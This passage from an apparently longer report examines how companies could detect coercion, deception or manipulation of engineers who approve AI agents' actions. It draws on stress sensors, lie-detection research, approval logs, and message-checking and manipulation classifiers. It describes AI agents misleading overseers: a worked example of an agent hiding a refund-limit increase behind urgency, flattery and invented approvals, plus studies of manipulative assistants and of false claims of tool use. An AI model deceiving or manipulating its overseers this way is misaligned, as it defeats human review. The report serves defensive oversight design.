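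The table gives the area under the curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a detector assigns a higher score to a randomly chosen stressful window than to a randomly chosen unstressful one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

| Recordings | Stressful periods | Comparison periods | Counting responses | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD (laboratory) | Speaking in front of evaluators | Rest and meditation | 0.897 | 0.890 |
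| Stress-Predict (laboratory) | A colour-naming puzzle and a gentler interview | Rest and relaxation | 0.563 | 0.564 |
| Nurse (hospital shifts) | Periods that nurses later rated as highly stressful | Periods that nurses later rated as free of stress | 0.553 | 0.541 |

At its standard threshold, the trained model flagged 58.3 per cent of the nurses' stressful windows and 53.5 per cent of the unstressful ones, so its alarms would be almost useless for telling whether a nurse was stressed.

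The detectors also barely beat guessing in Stress-Predict, whose participants were mostly seated, like the payments engineer. The nurses' walking and lifting therefore doesn't fully explain the poor hospital result. Much of the loss in performance occurred between two laboratories, when the type of stress changed. A detector that works for people who fear public humiliation may not work for people who are concentrating on a difficult task, and both kinds of stress could occur at an approval gate.

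Movement also inflated one laboratory result. In WESAD, participants stood and spoke during the stressful task, and a measure of wrist movement alone achieved an AUROC of 0.828. When Kwon and colleagues compared windows with similar heart rates, skin conductance and temperature together still reached 0.935, so the skin signal was not just a by-product of a faster heart rate. Wristbands can therefore detect some kinds of stress in still people under controlled conditions.

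A personal baseline might improve on these results, but giving each nurse her own alarm threshold would not. For the 13 nurses with both kinds of window, Kwon and colleagues also ranked each nurse's windows against one another, and the median AUROC was 0.511 (range 0.370 to 0.725). Personal thresholds would leave these figures unchanged because they would not change the order of each nurse's windows. A separate model for each nurse, closer to Gupta and Gao's approach, might do better, but Kwon and colleagues did not test one.

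The hospital data also have weaknesses. They cover only 15 nurses, and the record of who was stressed is unreliable. An algorithm picked out possible stressful events during the shift, and the nurses rated them from memory at the end. Kwon and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the error comes from the detectors and how much from the ratings.

The wider evidence from daily life is also discouraging. *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings* (Sharma, Janakiraman and Chen, 2026) reviewed 34 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Most compared data from wearables with short questionnaires that participants answered on their phones. In one study of eight police officers, the wearable data explained between 1 and 23 per cent of the variation in reported stress. In another, of 657 information workers, the data explained 2 to 3 per cent.

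Some studies did much better. Two small ones reported 100 per cent accuracy. Another followed university students for three days and classified their stress minute by minute. Its classifier caught 91 per cent of the stressful minutes, though 43 per cent of its alarms were false. High figures need checking, because Sharma and colleagues found possible data leakage in 19 of the 34 studies. Leakage means that information from the test data gets into the training data, for instance when both contain recordings of the same person. It can make a detector seem more accurate than it would be for new people. Most of the studies estimated stress over a whole day or shift, while an overseer may approve a request within minutes.

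People can misjudge or forget their own stress, so a sensor may be right even when it disagrees with a questionnaire. Coercion is easier to verify in an experiment because the researchers know whom they threatened.

### Deceived people can be calm

The experiments on coercion also illustrate why these sensors are poorly suited to detecting deception. In the 2012 study, 28 of the 29 participants believed the laptop belonged to the researcher who played its owner, and 25 believed they had learned its password by accident. They held these false beliefs while watching the video during which the system recorded its baseline for calm.

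False beliefs can also cause stress. In a 2010 study, participants wrongly thought they had destroyed someone's data, and their readings rose because the belief was alarming, not because it was false.

### An experiment that could separate coercion from strain

The most useful experiment would compare coerced approvals with free approvals that are equally stressful. Participants would wear sensors for several days while they reviewed requests from an AI agent, so that the baseline included ordinary work as well as rest. Some decisions would be routine and others hard. The hard ones would come with a countdown, a bonus for a correct answer and a stranger in the room demanding a quick decision. In half of the hard cases, chosen at random, the stranger would also threaten to cancel pay the participant had already earned unless they approved the request.

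The threat would probably make coerced approvals more stressful than free ones, so the researchers would have to compare them with free approvals that were similarly stressful. Kwon and colleagues matched heart rates by sorting each person's time windows into bands of five beats per minute and keeping equal numbers of stressful and unstressful windows in each band. The researchers could match coerced and free approvals in the same way, and also by how stressed participants said they were. To avoid overstating the detector's performance, they would fix its settings in advance, test it on new people and measure sensitivity only among those who gave in to the threat.

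If the detector still distinguished the two groups, that would be evidence that coercion produces its own bodily signals. If it did no better than guessing, the sensor would be detecting only strain. An alarm could then still justify pausing before a high-stakes approval, since a badly strained overseer may decide poorly, but it would not be evidence that someone had threatened her.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the earlier ones. Estimating a sensitivity of around 90 per cent to within ten percentage points requires about 35 coerced approvals. If people gave in as rarely as they did in 2012, when four of 29 complied, the researchers would have to threaten about 250 people. More frightening threats would reduce that number, but ethics boards limit how frightening a threat can be. Gupta reports that the university's board repeatedly rejected the plans for the 2012 study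 before approving a threat to complain to a professor.

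## Can an overseer's manner, answers or working habits reveal pressure?

A company can look for pressure on its overseers without making them wear sensors. Colleagues might notice that the engineer seems unlike herself, an interviewer might ask whether anyone has threatened her, or software might compare how she works today with how she usually works. The results below for observers and interviewers come from research on lying and domestic abuse, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen at an approval gate.

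### Can people tell when someone is lying?

Suppose a colleague overhears the end of the threatening call and asks the engineer whether everything is all right, and she says yes. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the research on how well people recognise lies, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 speakers. The judges did not know the speakers, encountered them only briefly, and had no special training or equipment.

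On average, the judges classified 54 per cent of statements correctly. Guessing would have given about 50 per cent, because half of the statements in a typical experiment were lies. The judges recognised 47 per cent of the lies (their sensitivity) and 61 per cent of the truths, which leaves a false-alarm rate of 39 per cent. A liar is therefore only slightly more likely to arouse suspicion than an honest person.

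Bond and DePaulo note that this small advantage over guessing is real and about as large as a typical effect in social psychology. But it is of little use to a colleague who has to judge one engineer on one occasion.

Part of the difficulty is that people expect liars to fidget, avoid eye contact and struggle to speak. Bond and DePaulo suggest that honest people who badly need to be believed may do the same, and they found that speakers with a strong motive to be believed appeared more deceptive. *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, a set of meta-analyses from 2011, found that people also strongly associate deception with apparent incompetence. A new employee who gives a muddled explanation of an honest approval could therefore attract more suspicion than an experienced engineer who is hiding a threat.

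The judges were better at detecting lies when they could hear the person speaking than when they could only see them, so a phone call to the engineer would probably be more useful than a camera at her desk.

Giving the task to a specialist might not help. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes Bond and DePaulo's later analysis of individual judges. The best judge was right about 75 per cent of the time, no better than the luckiest guesser would have done, and experienced judges were no more accurate than inexperienced ones. A close colleague might do better because he knows how the engineer normally behaves. Bond and DePaulo's 2006 analysis doesn't test this because it excluded studies in which the judges already knew the speakers.

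### Polygraphs and voice analysis

A polygraph records bodily signals such as heart rate while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers from changes in those signals whether the answers are true. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) used 57 studies to estimate polygraph accuracy and concluded that tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people not trained to beat them.

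Most of these studies used mock crimes, where getting caught had few consequences. The council judged that polygraphs would almost certainly be less accurate on real incidents. It expected even lower accuracy when employers screen staff with general questions, such as whether they have ever revealed a secret, because both sides may be unsure what counts as a truthful answer. Proponents of one common technique still claim at least 90 per cent accuracy and cite the council's report in support, but critics say they misread it.

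A polygraph examiner can at least ask an overseer about a specific incident, such as "Did anyone threaten you over this approval?" But the council warns that fear and anxiety affect the readings even when people tell the truth. Honest people may also react like liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already think they are guilty. An engineer who fears for her son might react strongly to any question about the approval, whatever she answers. The test also takes several hours, which is far too long for routine approvals.

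Voice stress analysis is quicker and works over the telephone. Its manufacturers claim that the effort of deceiving causes tiny tremors in the voice. The National Institute of Justice's *Voice Stress Analysis* (2008) describes a test of two such programs in an Oklahoma jail. Researchers asked 319 recently arrested men about their drug use and compared the answers with urine tests.

On average, the programs flagged 15 per cent of the deceptive answers and 8.5 per cent of the truthful ones. The better program caught 21 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the truthful answers. The other caught 8 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the truthful answers, so it was more likely to flag a truthful answer than a lie. Unlike most laboratory experiments, this test involved people who had something to lose, and their answers could be checked independently.

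The men did lie less when they thought a computer could catch them. Fourteen per cent gave deceptive answers, compared with 40 per cent in an earlier survey at the same jail that did not use the software. The earlier survey was longer and involved different men, so the software may not explain the whole difference. A similar warning might deter a bribed engineer from lying. It would probably do less to make a coerced engineer speak up, because she may fear the person coercing her more than the software.

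### Why detecting a lie is different from detecting duress

Even a perfect lie detector would show only whether the engineer believed her answers, not whether she was under duress. The result would depend on what the interviewer asked and what she knew. The table shows this for two questions an interviewer might ask about the refund change, assuming the change is harmful in every case except the last.

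| Engineer's situation | "Is this change safe?" "Yes." | "Has anyone threatened you?" "No." |
|---|---|---|
| Coerced | A lie if she knows or suspects that it is harmful | A lie |
| Deceived or manipulated | An honest mistake | True |
| Bribed | A lie if she knows or suspects that it is harmful | True |
| Free, informed and nervous about an outage | True | True, but she may look as if she is lying |

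Only the coerced engineer lies in answer to the second question, so a lie detector could help there if it were accurate. If nobody asks it, she may not have to lie, because she can press Approve in silence or truthfully describe what the code does.

A coerced engineer's motives also differ from those of the liars in most experiments, who want to be believed. She might hope that her colleague notices something, and hesitate or choose odd words on purpose. Or she might try much harder to sound convincing than someone lying in a laboratory, because she thinks her son's safety depends on it. The 47 per cent figure could therefore be too low or too high for people under duress.

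### Asking directly about threats

Doctors who ask patients about domestic abuse have a problem closer to the company's. The victim usually knows that someone is hurting or threatening her, but may deny it for fear of the consequences. Researchers have measured how well short questionnaires identify victims.

The USPSTF's *Intimate Partner Violence and Caregiver Abuse of Older or Vulnerable Adults* (2025), a recommendation from an American panel on preventive medicine, summarises 17 studies of questionnaires that screen for abuse. In the nine that tested questions about abuse by a partner in the past year, sensitivity ranged from 26 to 87 per cent and the false-alarm rate from 3 to 20 per cent. For questions about current or ongoing abuse, sensitivity ranged from 12 to 94 per cent. Asking can clearly work, but how well it works depends heavily on the questions, the people and the setting.

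One of the better questionnaires has only four questions, on whether a current or former partner has, in the past year, humiliated or emotionally abused the patient, made her afraid, forced her into sexual activity, or physically hurt her. Sohal, Eldridge and Feder (2007), in *The sensitivity and specificity of four questions (HARK)*, gave it to 232 women from doctors' waiting rooms in east London. A 30-item questionnaire identified 53 of the women as abused. Of these 53, 81 per cent answered "yes" to at least one of the four questions, as did 5 per cent of the other women.

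This is far better than observers did at detecting lies, but the two results measure different things. Sohal and colleagues compared each woman's answers on one questionnaire with her answers on another. A woman who hid abuse on both would count as correctly cleared, so the true sensitivity could be lower than 81 per cent. The researchers also excluded women who came with another adult or with a child over four, and some of them may have come with a controlling partner. Only 54 per cent of eligible women took part, after an adjustment for those who agreed but never came back.

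The women in the study could also say yes without setting off an investigation. They filled in the forms themselves in a private room, and all received information about local services. At the payments company, a "yes" would presumably stop the approval the caller had demanded, so the engineer would have a stronger reason to lie. The USPSTF reports that people may not disclose abuse even when a clinician asks, partly because they worry about their safety and what will happen next. Laws that require clinicians to report abuse can add to that fear. A company that called the police after every "yes" might get fewer honest answers.

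Domestic abuse often involves many incidents, which a question about the past year can pick up, whereas an overseer may have received a single threatening phone call an hour ago. Subtler pressure is easier to miss. *Design and Development of a Suite of Intimate Partner Violence Screening*, an account of how researchers built a screening app, notes that a well-tested set of four questions, about being hurt, insulted, threatened or screamed at, fails to identify coercive and controlling behaviour. The researchers added questions about specific forms of control, such as a partner deciding what someone wears. A questionnaire for overseers might similarly ask whether anyone has told them not to discuss a request or has insisted that they handle it themselves.

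Such questions work only for pressure that the overseer recognises.

### Why assessors see people alone

Living organ donors in the United Kingdom have to convince an independent assessor that they are acting freely. The Human Tissue Authority arranges for the assessor to interview the donor and the recipient, separately and together (HTA, 2022). The assessor also asks whether the donor understands the risks and expects no reward. The regulations require a report on any evidence of duress, coercion or an offer of a reward, and on any difficulties of communication.

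The separate interview lets a donor speak without the person who may be applying the pressure. The joint interview can show how the two behave together and whether their accounts agree. Neither interview removes the pressure, so a donor who would have to go home to an angry family may give the same answer in private.

Doctors disagree about how well clinicians notice pressure on patients who ask for help to die. In *Doctors tell assisted dying committee* (2025), Humanists UK, which campaigns for assisted dying, reports that a medical director of assisted-dying services in California told British MPs he had never seen even a suspected case of coercion. He said his team gets the family out of the room, and that "people are just not that good as actors". Baroness Finlay, a palliative care consultant who has warned about the dangers of legalisation, told The Independent that it is "often almost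 impossible" to detect coercion.

These opinions come from people on opposite sides of a political debate. A doctor who has never suspected coercion may have had no coerced patients, or may have missed them. The claim about acting also fits badly with Bond and DePaulo's results, in which judges believed more than half of the lies told by untrained speakers.

Little research exists to settle the dispute. *Freiwilligkeit bei Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz* (Braun, Henking and colleagues, 2026), a German paper on whether requests for assisted suicide are voluntary, reports that no comprehensive empirical study of the question exists. It adds that outside influence is often hard to detect reliably, and that it is also hard to decide when influence makes a choice involuntary. Professionals who assess mental capacity have a similar difficulty. One theme from interviews with them, in *Mental capacity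 assessment in the multi-professional real world*, was that "it's our prejudices which draw the line" at undue influence.

Braun and colleagues still recommend several precautions. Assessors should speak to the person without relatives present, ask exactly what part other people played in the decision, and look systematically for threats, offers, emotional pressure and one-sided arguments. One person should give the advice, another should judge whether the choice is free, and a third should provide the assistance. Assessors should also look for unintentional pressure.

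With these precautions, someone at the payments company with no stake in the refund change would speak to the engineer before it goes live. Her manager would be a poor choice, because he may be the source of the pressure. The AI agent seeking approval should not ask the questions or have access to the conversation. Asking "Who else has talked to you about this change, and what did they want?" would probably reveal more than asking "Are you all right?", because the company can check the facts in her answer.

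Privacy is harder to arrange for an overseer who works from home. The US Preventive Services Task Force warns that during a virtual appointment, a partner or caregiver may overhear the patient's answers. Someone threatening the overseer could likewise listen on a second phone or sit just outside the camera's view. Meeting in person would reduce this risk but delay the approval, so a company could reasonably reserve it for the few actions that would do the most damage.

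### What typing and mouse movements could add

Software can monitor every approval without asking the engineer anything. It can record how long she holds down each key, how long she waits between keys, how often she corrects herself, and how quickly and directly she moves the mouse. It can also record the order in which she opens pages and how long she hesitates before pressing a button. It then compares these measurements with those from her earlier sessions and raises an alarm if they differ enough.

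Fear could plausibly change how an engineer types. Her hands might shake, or she might stop typing to listen to instructions. But a sore wrist, a new keyboard, an unfamiliar type of code or an urgent outage could also change her typing. Skin conductance, too, can change for reasons other than fear.

The software also has little to measure at an approval gate. Someone who writes emails all day produces thousands of keystrokes, but an approval may take only some scrolling and one click. Requiring a written explanation would produce more typing but slow down every approval.

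Banks face a similar task when a fraudster on the phone talks a customer into sending him money. The customer uses her own password and device, so identity checks don't catch the fraud. Long pauses, or repeated switching between the payment page and another window, might suggest that someone is dictating the steps. For an engineer overseeing an AI system, these signs would be most useful if the caller stayed on the line. If he threatened her in the morning and hung up, she might approve the change he wanted that afternoon without any unusual pauses. A deceived customer may also be calm and cooperative, so software that catches bank fraud would not necessarily detect duress.

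A company considering such software should check a vendor's accuracy figure by asking how many confirmed cases it covers, how the vendor confirmed them, and whether the comparison sessions included honest customers who were hurried, confused or on the phone to a relative. Cases that customers reported to their bank are a biased sample, because the sessions of victims who never complained may be counted as normal.

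### What an approval log could show

Without any keystroke data, an approval system can record many useful facts, such as when a request arrived, what the engineer opened and for how long, what she asked and what she decided. The table lists some patterns that would justify a closer look, with the innocent explanations that make each one weak evidence by itself.

| Pattern in the log | How pressure could cause it | Innocent explanation |
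|---|---|---|
| She approves a long change after a few seconds | She already knows that she has to approve it | She read it earlier on another screen |
| She keeps a short change open for an hour | She is afraid or is waiting for instructions | She went to lunch |
| She refuses a request, then approves it unchanged | Someone threatened or wore her down after the refusal | A colleague answered her question in person |
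| She approves every request from one agent or colleague, but refuses some from others | That agent or colleague has influence over her | Their work is better |
| She approves at an hour when she never works | Somebody else set the deadline | An outage |
| She skips a step that she normally takes, such as opening the test report | She does not want to see, or record, what is wrong | The report has the same result every day |

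Reading time is an inexact measure because the log records how long a page was open, not whether the engineer was reading it. The approval rate also means little unless the quality of the requests is known. If 98 per cent of them are sound, an engineer who approves 98 per cent may be judging every request correctly or approving requests at random.

The engineer's working habits are most informative when compared with her own habits on similar work. A two-minute review might be normal for a change to a button's colour but alarming for a change to refunds. The company therefore needs enough of her past reviews of refund changes to know how much her reading time usually varies. Collecting enough reviews may take months for rare and dangerous actions, which are also the ones an attacker is most likely to want approved.

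### Why routine approval hides coercion

These comparisons assume that the engineer normally reviews requests with some care. In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON 34, Sabri argues that people who see many confirmation prompts can get used to them and put less effort into checking each one. With this approval fatigue, the person still presses the button, but the approval no longer means that anyone has verified the action.

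Approval fatigue makes coercion harder to detect because hurried approvals become normal. Suppose a careful engineer usually spends four to twelve minutes reviewing a refund change. If a caller forces her to approve one and she does so in 20 seconds, the anomaly is obvious in the log. A forced approval by an engineer who approves everything within 20 seconds would not stand out. If fear made this second engineer read more slowly than usual, she might even look more conscientious.

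A bad approval from a careless overseer is also almost worthless as evidence of coercion. In an invented example, a careful engineer approves 5 in 100 harmful changes when she is free and 95 in 100 when someone threatens her, so she is 19 times as likely to approve a harmful change under threat. If a careless engineer approves 95 in 100 in either case, her approval gives the company no information about whether she was threatened.

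Sabri proposes a way to measure overseers' attention. Before approving an action, the person types a plain-language prediction of what the agent is about to do. The test software compares the prediction with what the agent does, not with the agent's own description. Some requests contain deliberate faults, such as a hidden change to a setting, a missing side effect or a misleading summary. The measure is how often people catch these faults and how often they wrongly flag clean requests.

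Sabri plans to compare this method with an ordinary confirmation button and with questions generated by the agent. Sabri also wants to test whether a compromised agent could use its questions to mislead the person answering them. The poster's abstract describes the method but gives no results, so it is too early to say whether typed predictions reduce approval fatigue or become another routine.

A typed prediction would be better at exposing deception than coercion. If the agent has told the engineer that the refund change affects only internal test accounts, she will predict that, and the mismatch with the change's actual effect will reveal her false belief. The engineer being threatened by a caller may know exactly what the change does and describe it accurately.

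Deliberately faulty requests could also help detect coercion by showing how well the engineer performs when nobody is threatening her. If she normally catches nine out of ten hidden faults in refund changes, it would be surprising for her to approve a real change with an obvious fault. She may have just missed it, but the company would have a reason to speak to her in private before the change goes live.

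## Can checks on messages and circumstances reveal deception or manipulation?

A deceived or manipulated engineer may show no sign that anything is wrong, so the best evidence is in the messages she received, such as a summary, a deadline or a claim about who wants a change. The company can save those messages and, before the change takes effect, check them against the code and the calendar and with the people they mention. This works only for channels that the company records.

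### Four checks on one request

Suppose the AI agent asks the engineer at 4:40 pm to approve a change to the refund software. Its summary reads: "Corrects the wording of an error message. All tests pass." In a covering message, the agent adds that the head of finance needs the change before the 5 pm payment run, that a security reviewer has already cleared it, and that it should be quick for someone who knows the code so well. The change does correct the error message, but it also raises from £500 to £50,000 the largest refund the agent can make without a second signature.

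Comparing the summary with the action would expose the new limit. Software outside the agent's control lists what the change would do, including the files it alters, the settings it changes and the permissions it grants. It then compares this list with the summary and looks for anything that appears in only one of them. The engineer's approval should apply only to the exact version the software checked, or the agent could substitute different code afterwards.

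Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, tested a simple version of this check on 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents. Their score s combines three measures between 0 and 1:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

Scope measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of changed code. File type measures whether the change touches the kinds of file the description mentions. Task type measures whether the wording fits the kind of work. A description that wrongly claims new tests might get 0.8 for scope, 0.2 for file type and 0.8 for task type. Its overall score would be 0.56, below the threshold of 0.61, so the software would flag it.

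The score flagged 406 pull requests, or 1.7 per cent. The rate ranged from 0.4 per cent for the agent Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. In a sample of 600 pull requests that people had labelled, it flagged 55 per cent of the clearly mismatched descriptions, and 74 per cent of its flags were correct. The 1.7 per cent is therefore only a rough guide to how often descriptions mislead, and it includes careless or unfinished descriptions as well as any deceptive ones.

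Reviewers accepted 28 per cent of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80 per cent of the others. They may have noticed the mismatches. But some flagged descriptions were obvious placeholders, so the lower acceptance rate doesn't show that reviewers would notice a skilful deception.

Gong and colleagues also classified 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions. The most common fault, found in 45 per cent, was claiming a change that the code did not contain. Another 22 per cent left out significant changes, as the refund summary does. The simple score would probably miss the change to the refund limit, because changing one number barely affects the code's length or the types of file.

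A language model that reads both the description and the code could do better. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (2025), a benchmark for this task, includes instructions for a model to check whether the description matches the actual changes, whether the components it names changed, whether its scope is right, and whether it omits anything important or contains anything false. The check for omissions is the most likely to catch the new limit.

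Checking the claim that all tests pass requires a different record, the log of the tools the agent used. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) counts how often an agent claims to have done something without using the tool for it. Two people who counted these claims independently agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed mainly over vague claims such as "I've checked that", which could mean just that the agent had reread the conversation. An approval gate could avoid this ambiguity by requiring the agent to link each claim to an entry in the log.

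To confirm who made the request, the engineer phones the head of finance on a number from the company directory, because an attacker may control any number or link in the message. She asks, "What did you ask the agent to change?", because a busy manager might say yes to "Did you ask for the refund fix?" She also asks the security reviewer which version he cleared. A call like this would have exposed the invented colleagues in the incident with the open-source maintainer. But it can't show that the request is sound, since someone may have deceived the head of finance too.

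The engineer should check the reason and the deadline separately. She can check them against the original complaint about the error message and the finance calendar, provided that the agent can't edit either record. She may find that the payment run does start at 5 pm but has nothing to do with the error message, which would make the deadline irrelevant. She won't be able to confirm or refute some claims in time. An approval gate should give such claims no weight, because they were part of the reason AI reviewers approved flawed code in the experiments by Smith and colleagues.

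The last check is to scan the message for signs of pressure. The refund message contains urgency, flattery, an appeal to authority and a claim of support, but an honest request could contain all four. A scanner can find the statement that a security reviewer cleared the change, but the text alone doesn't show whether the reviewer exists. Scanning is most useful for picking out statements that someone should verify.

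### How software scans for manipulation

One kind of scanner is a classifier, a program trained on conversations that people have labeled as manipulative or not. It learns which patterns of words distinguish the two groups, then gives each new conversation a score. The company chooses the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more manipulation but also causes more false alarms.

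A general language model can also check for manipulation without special training. The company gives it a definition of manipulation and the conversation, then asks for a yes-or-no answer or a score. In intent-aware prompting, the model summarises what each speaker is trying to achieve, then uses those summaries to judge the conversation.

*Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions* (Pi, Becker and Bettison, 2025) tested intent-aware prompting in eight decision scenarios, from choosing lunch to investing savings or moving abroad for work. Language models played both the assistants and the users, whose personalities came from an existing dataset. About 80 per cent of the assistants had instructions to support the user's goals, and the rest had instructions to steer the user towards a decision that contradicted those goals.

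When the detector had to answer yes or no, it missed 73 per cent of the malicious assistants and wrongly flagged only 0.2 per cent of the benign ones. When Pi and colleagues then asked it for a score from 0 to 10 and used a threshold of 2, it missed 20 per cent and wrongly flagged 2 per cent. The scores therefore reflected much of the manipulation that the yes-or-no answers had missed.

Results varied between scenarios. Pi and colleagues report that detection worked best for financial decisions and suggest that misleading investment claims are easier to recognise. The detector did do best on financial decisions when it answered yes or no, but when it gave scores, it did slightly better on routine choices such as lunch. Using the scores, it wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the benign assistants when users asked whether to report unethical behaviour at work.

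These figures probably overstate how well the method would work at an approval gate. Pi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best results on the conversations they had generated, and new conversations might need a different one. In those conversations, malicious assistants opposed the user's goals and benign ones supported them, so the detector may partly have learned to detect disagreement rather than manipulation. An agent that honestly tells the engineer she is wrong to refuse a change would be a harder test.

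Planning made the manipulation more effective and less conspicuous. Without a plan, simulated users accepted 2 per cent of the malicious recommendations when the assistant had one attempt, and 6 per cent when it could respond to the user and try again. With a plan, these figures rose to 15 and 36 per cent, yet the conversations received lower manipulation scores in every scenario. Pi and colleagues considered it unethical to expose people to potentially harmful manipulation, so the acceptance rates come from language models playing people and can't be used to predict how often an engineer would give in.

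### Performance on other kinds of conversation

An approval request differs from advice about lunch or a holiday, so a scanner has to work on conversations unlike those used to develop it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several detectors on film dialogue, transcripts of unscripted web videos and courtroom exchanges in *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection*. GPT-5 Chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 received no special training, while the small model, MiniCPM3-4B, was trained separately on each kind of conversation. The table gives each detector's sensitivity, then its false-alarm rate, which is calculated from the published results and the size of each test set.

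| Conversations | GPT-5 Chat | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film dialogue | 96% / 80% | 92% / 64% | 90% / 47% |
| Web videos | 94% / 85% | 71% / 57% | 90% / 43% |
| Courtroom exchanges | 46% / 5% | 40% / 1% | 99% / 21% |

GPT-5 Chat flagged nearly all the conversations in the web videos, including 85 per cent of the harmless ones, but missed more than half of the manipulation in the courtroom exchanges. A company that chose it because it was highly sensitive to manipulation in everyday talk could find that it misses manipulation in formal, carefully argued requests. Newer models may do better, but the company would have to test them on its own approval requests to know.

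Training helped the small model, but each test used the same kind of conversation as the training, so the gains may not transfer to other sources. *MentalManip* (2024), which introduced the film dataset, reports that training a model on Fox News material made it perform much worse on film dialogue. In the same work, GPT-4 Turbo wrongly flagged 312 of 899 harmless dialogues, and a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, flagged 895.

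People also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Gao and colleagues had three labellers per conversation, whose agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52. In *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025), which concerns conversations between several people, the five labellers reached 0.43 and found accusation, denial and feigned innocence especially hard to judge. Gao and colleagues tested their detectors on web videos that all the labellers agreed about, so the table leaves out the conversations that people found ambiguous.

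*CogManip* (2026) compared the manipulation scores that people and an AI judge gave to 1,680 dialogues. After adjusting for each scorer's tendency to score high or low, it found a correlation of 0.46, which it treats as strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the human scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the judge's scores.

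Distinguishing manipulation from persuasion is a particular problem at an approval gate, because most requests are supposed to persuade. In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) asked people to label simulated conversations between chatbots and users. The labellers saw manipulation in 84 per cent of conversations when the chatbot was told to manipulate, 75 per cent when it was told only to persuade, and 10 per cent when it was told to be helpful. Contro and colleagues conclude that neither their small classifier nor Gemini 2.5 Pro is reliable enough for real-world oversight.

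Even a scanner that judged text as people do might miss the messages that change an overseer's mind. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim, such as selling something or making the user dependent on it. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

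Shen and colleagues then applied nine measures from existing manipulation detectors to the transcripts. Eight had no detectable correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. When the researchers asked language models to predict the change directly, the predictions correlated better with the actual changes, at 0.38 to 0.46. The typical error was still 20 to 22 points, almost as large as the standard deviation of the actual changes, which was about 22.

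An alarm from a scanner is therefore evidence about the message, not about its effect on the engineer. The engineer might ignore obvious flattery but be misled by a mild, reasonable-sounding request that the scanner passes. A scanner's accuracy on messages is therefore only a limited guide to the share of manipulated approvals it would catch.

### Evidence from payment fraud

Banks have more experience with people who authorise a payment themselves because a fraudster has deceived them. In this authorised push payment fraud, the fraudster may pose as a seller, a bank or a relative in trouble. Many UK banks now compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. This can expose an impostor who supplies his own bank details, but a fake seller can avoid a mismatch by giving the real name on his account.

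*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested warnings and prompts on UK adults. Each participant used an imitation banking app for three payments: an invoice for a kitchen, a laptop from an online marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three was fraudulent, and participants earned more if they made the legitimate payments and avoided the fraudulent one. Altogether, 8,958 people completed all three tasks.

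Some participants saw warnings like those banks already used. Others saw warnings mainly when the app rated a payment as risky. Some versions also had prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. The table shows four of the eight versions.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Legitimate payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
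| Targeted warnings | No clear change | 65% |
| Ordinary warnings and extra buttons | 10% | About 43% |
| Targeted warnings and extra buttons | 4% | 50% |

Giving people an easy way to stop made much more difference than telling them about the danger. Adding messages about the money they might lose reduced the share who paid the fraudster by only about a fifth, and this effect disappeared by the third payment. The same messages had no effect on the false tax bill, perhaps because people feared legal trouble more than losing money. Targeted warnings combined with extra buttons still worked on the third payment, when only 1 per cent of participants paid the fraudster.

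The buttons also made people abandon honest payments. Even in the most effective version, legitimate payments fell from 57 to 50 per cent. Akesson and colleagues think they may have overestimated this drop, because they had warned participants that some payments might not be legitimate. The same warning could have helped people recognise the fraud. And no one was on the phone urging them to continue, as a real fraudster might have been.

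Because the buttons came as a set, the experiment can't show whether cancelling, postponing or calling the bank accounted for most of the effect. It also left the choice to the customer, so the results don't measure the effect of the bank imposing a hold or making the call itself.

People can get past a check that relies on their own answers, as figures from Santander show. *Future of friction in payments*, published by BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, reports that the bank stopped some customers who were paying for items on Facebook Marketplace. Of these customers, 7,950 then confirmed that they had seen the item in person, and their payments went through, but 240 of them (3 per cent) later reported a scam.

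Most of the 7,950 may therefore have been honest buyers who had answered wrongly the first time or wanted to avoid a delay. But of the 439 customers who fell victim to a Marketplace scam, 263 had changed their answers. Santander's figures don't include the number of people who gave up when the bank stopped them, so they can't show how much fraud the question prevented.

### What carries over to AI approvals

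The engineer's screen offers only Approve and Refuse. Refusing might seem rude or risky when a message claims that the head of finance is waiting. The payment experiment suggests adding two buttons next to Approve that are just as easy to use, one to postpone the request and one to call the person who supposedly made it. Postponing would also give the company time to check the summary and the deadline.

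Warnings should be rare, as in banking, so that people keep paying attention to them. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud* suggests that removing warnings from low-risk payments could keep habit and fatigue from making people less responsive to the others. An engineer who sees "This request may be misleading" forty times a day will probably stop reading it. A specific warning, such as "The summary does not mention that this change raises the refund limit to £50,000", gives her a fact to act on.

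Santander's experience suggests that a ticked confirmation box would be weak evidence that the engineer had verified the request. The system could instead record her call to the head of finance or obtain his confirmation directly.

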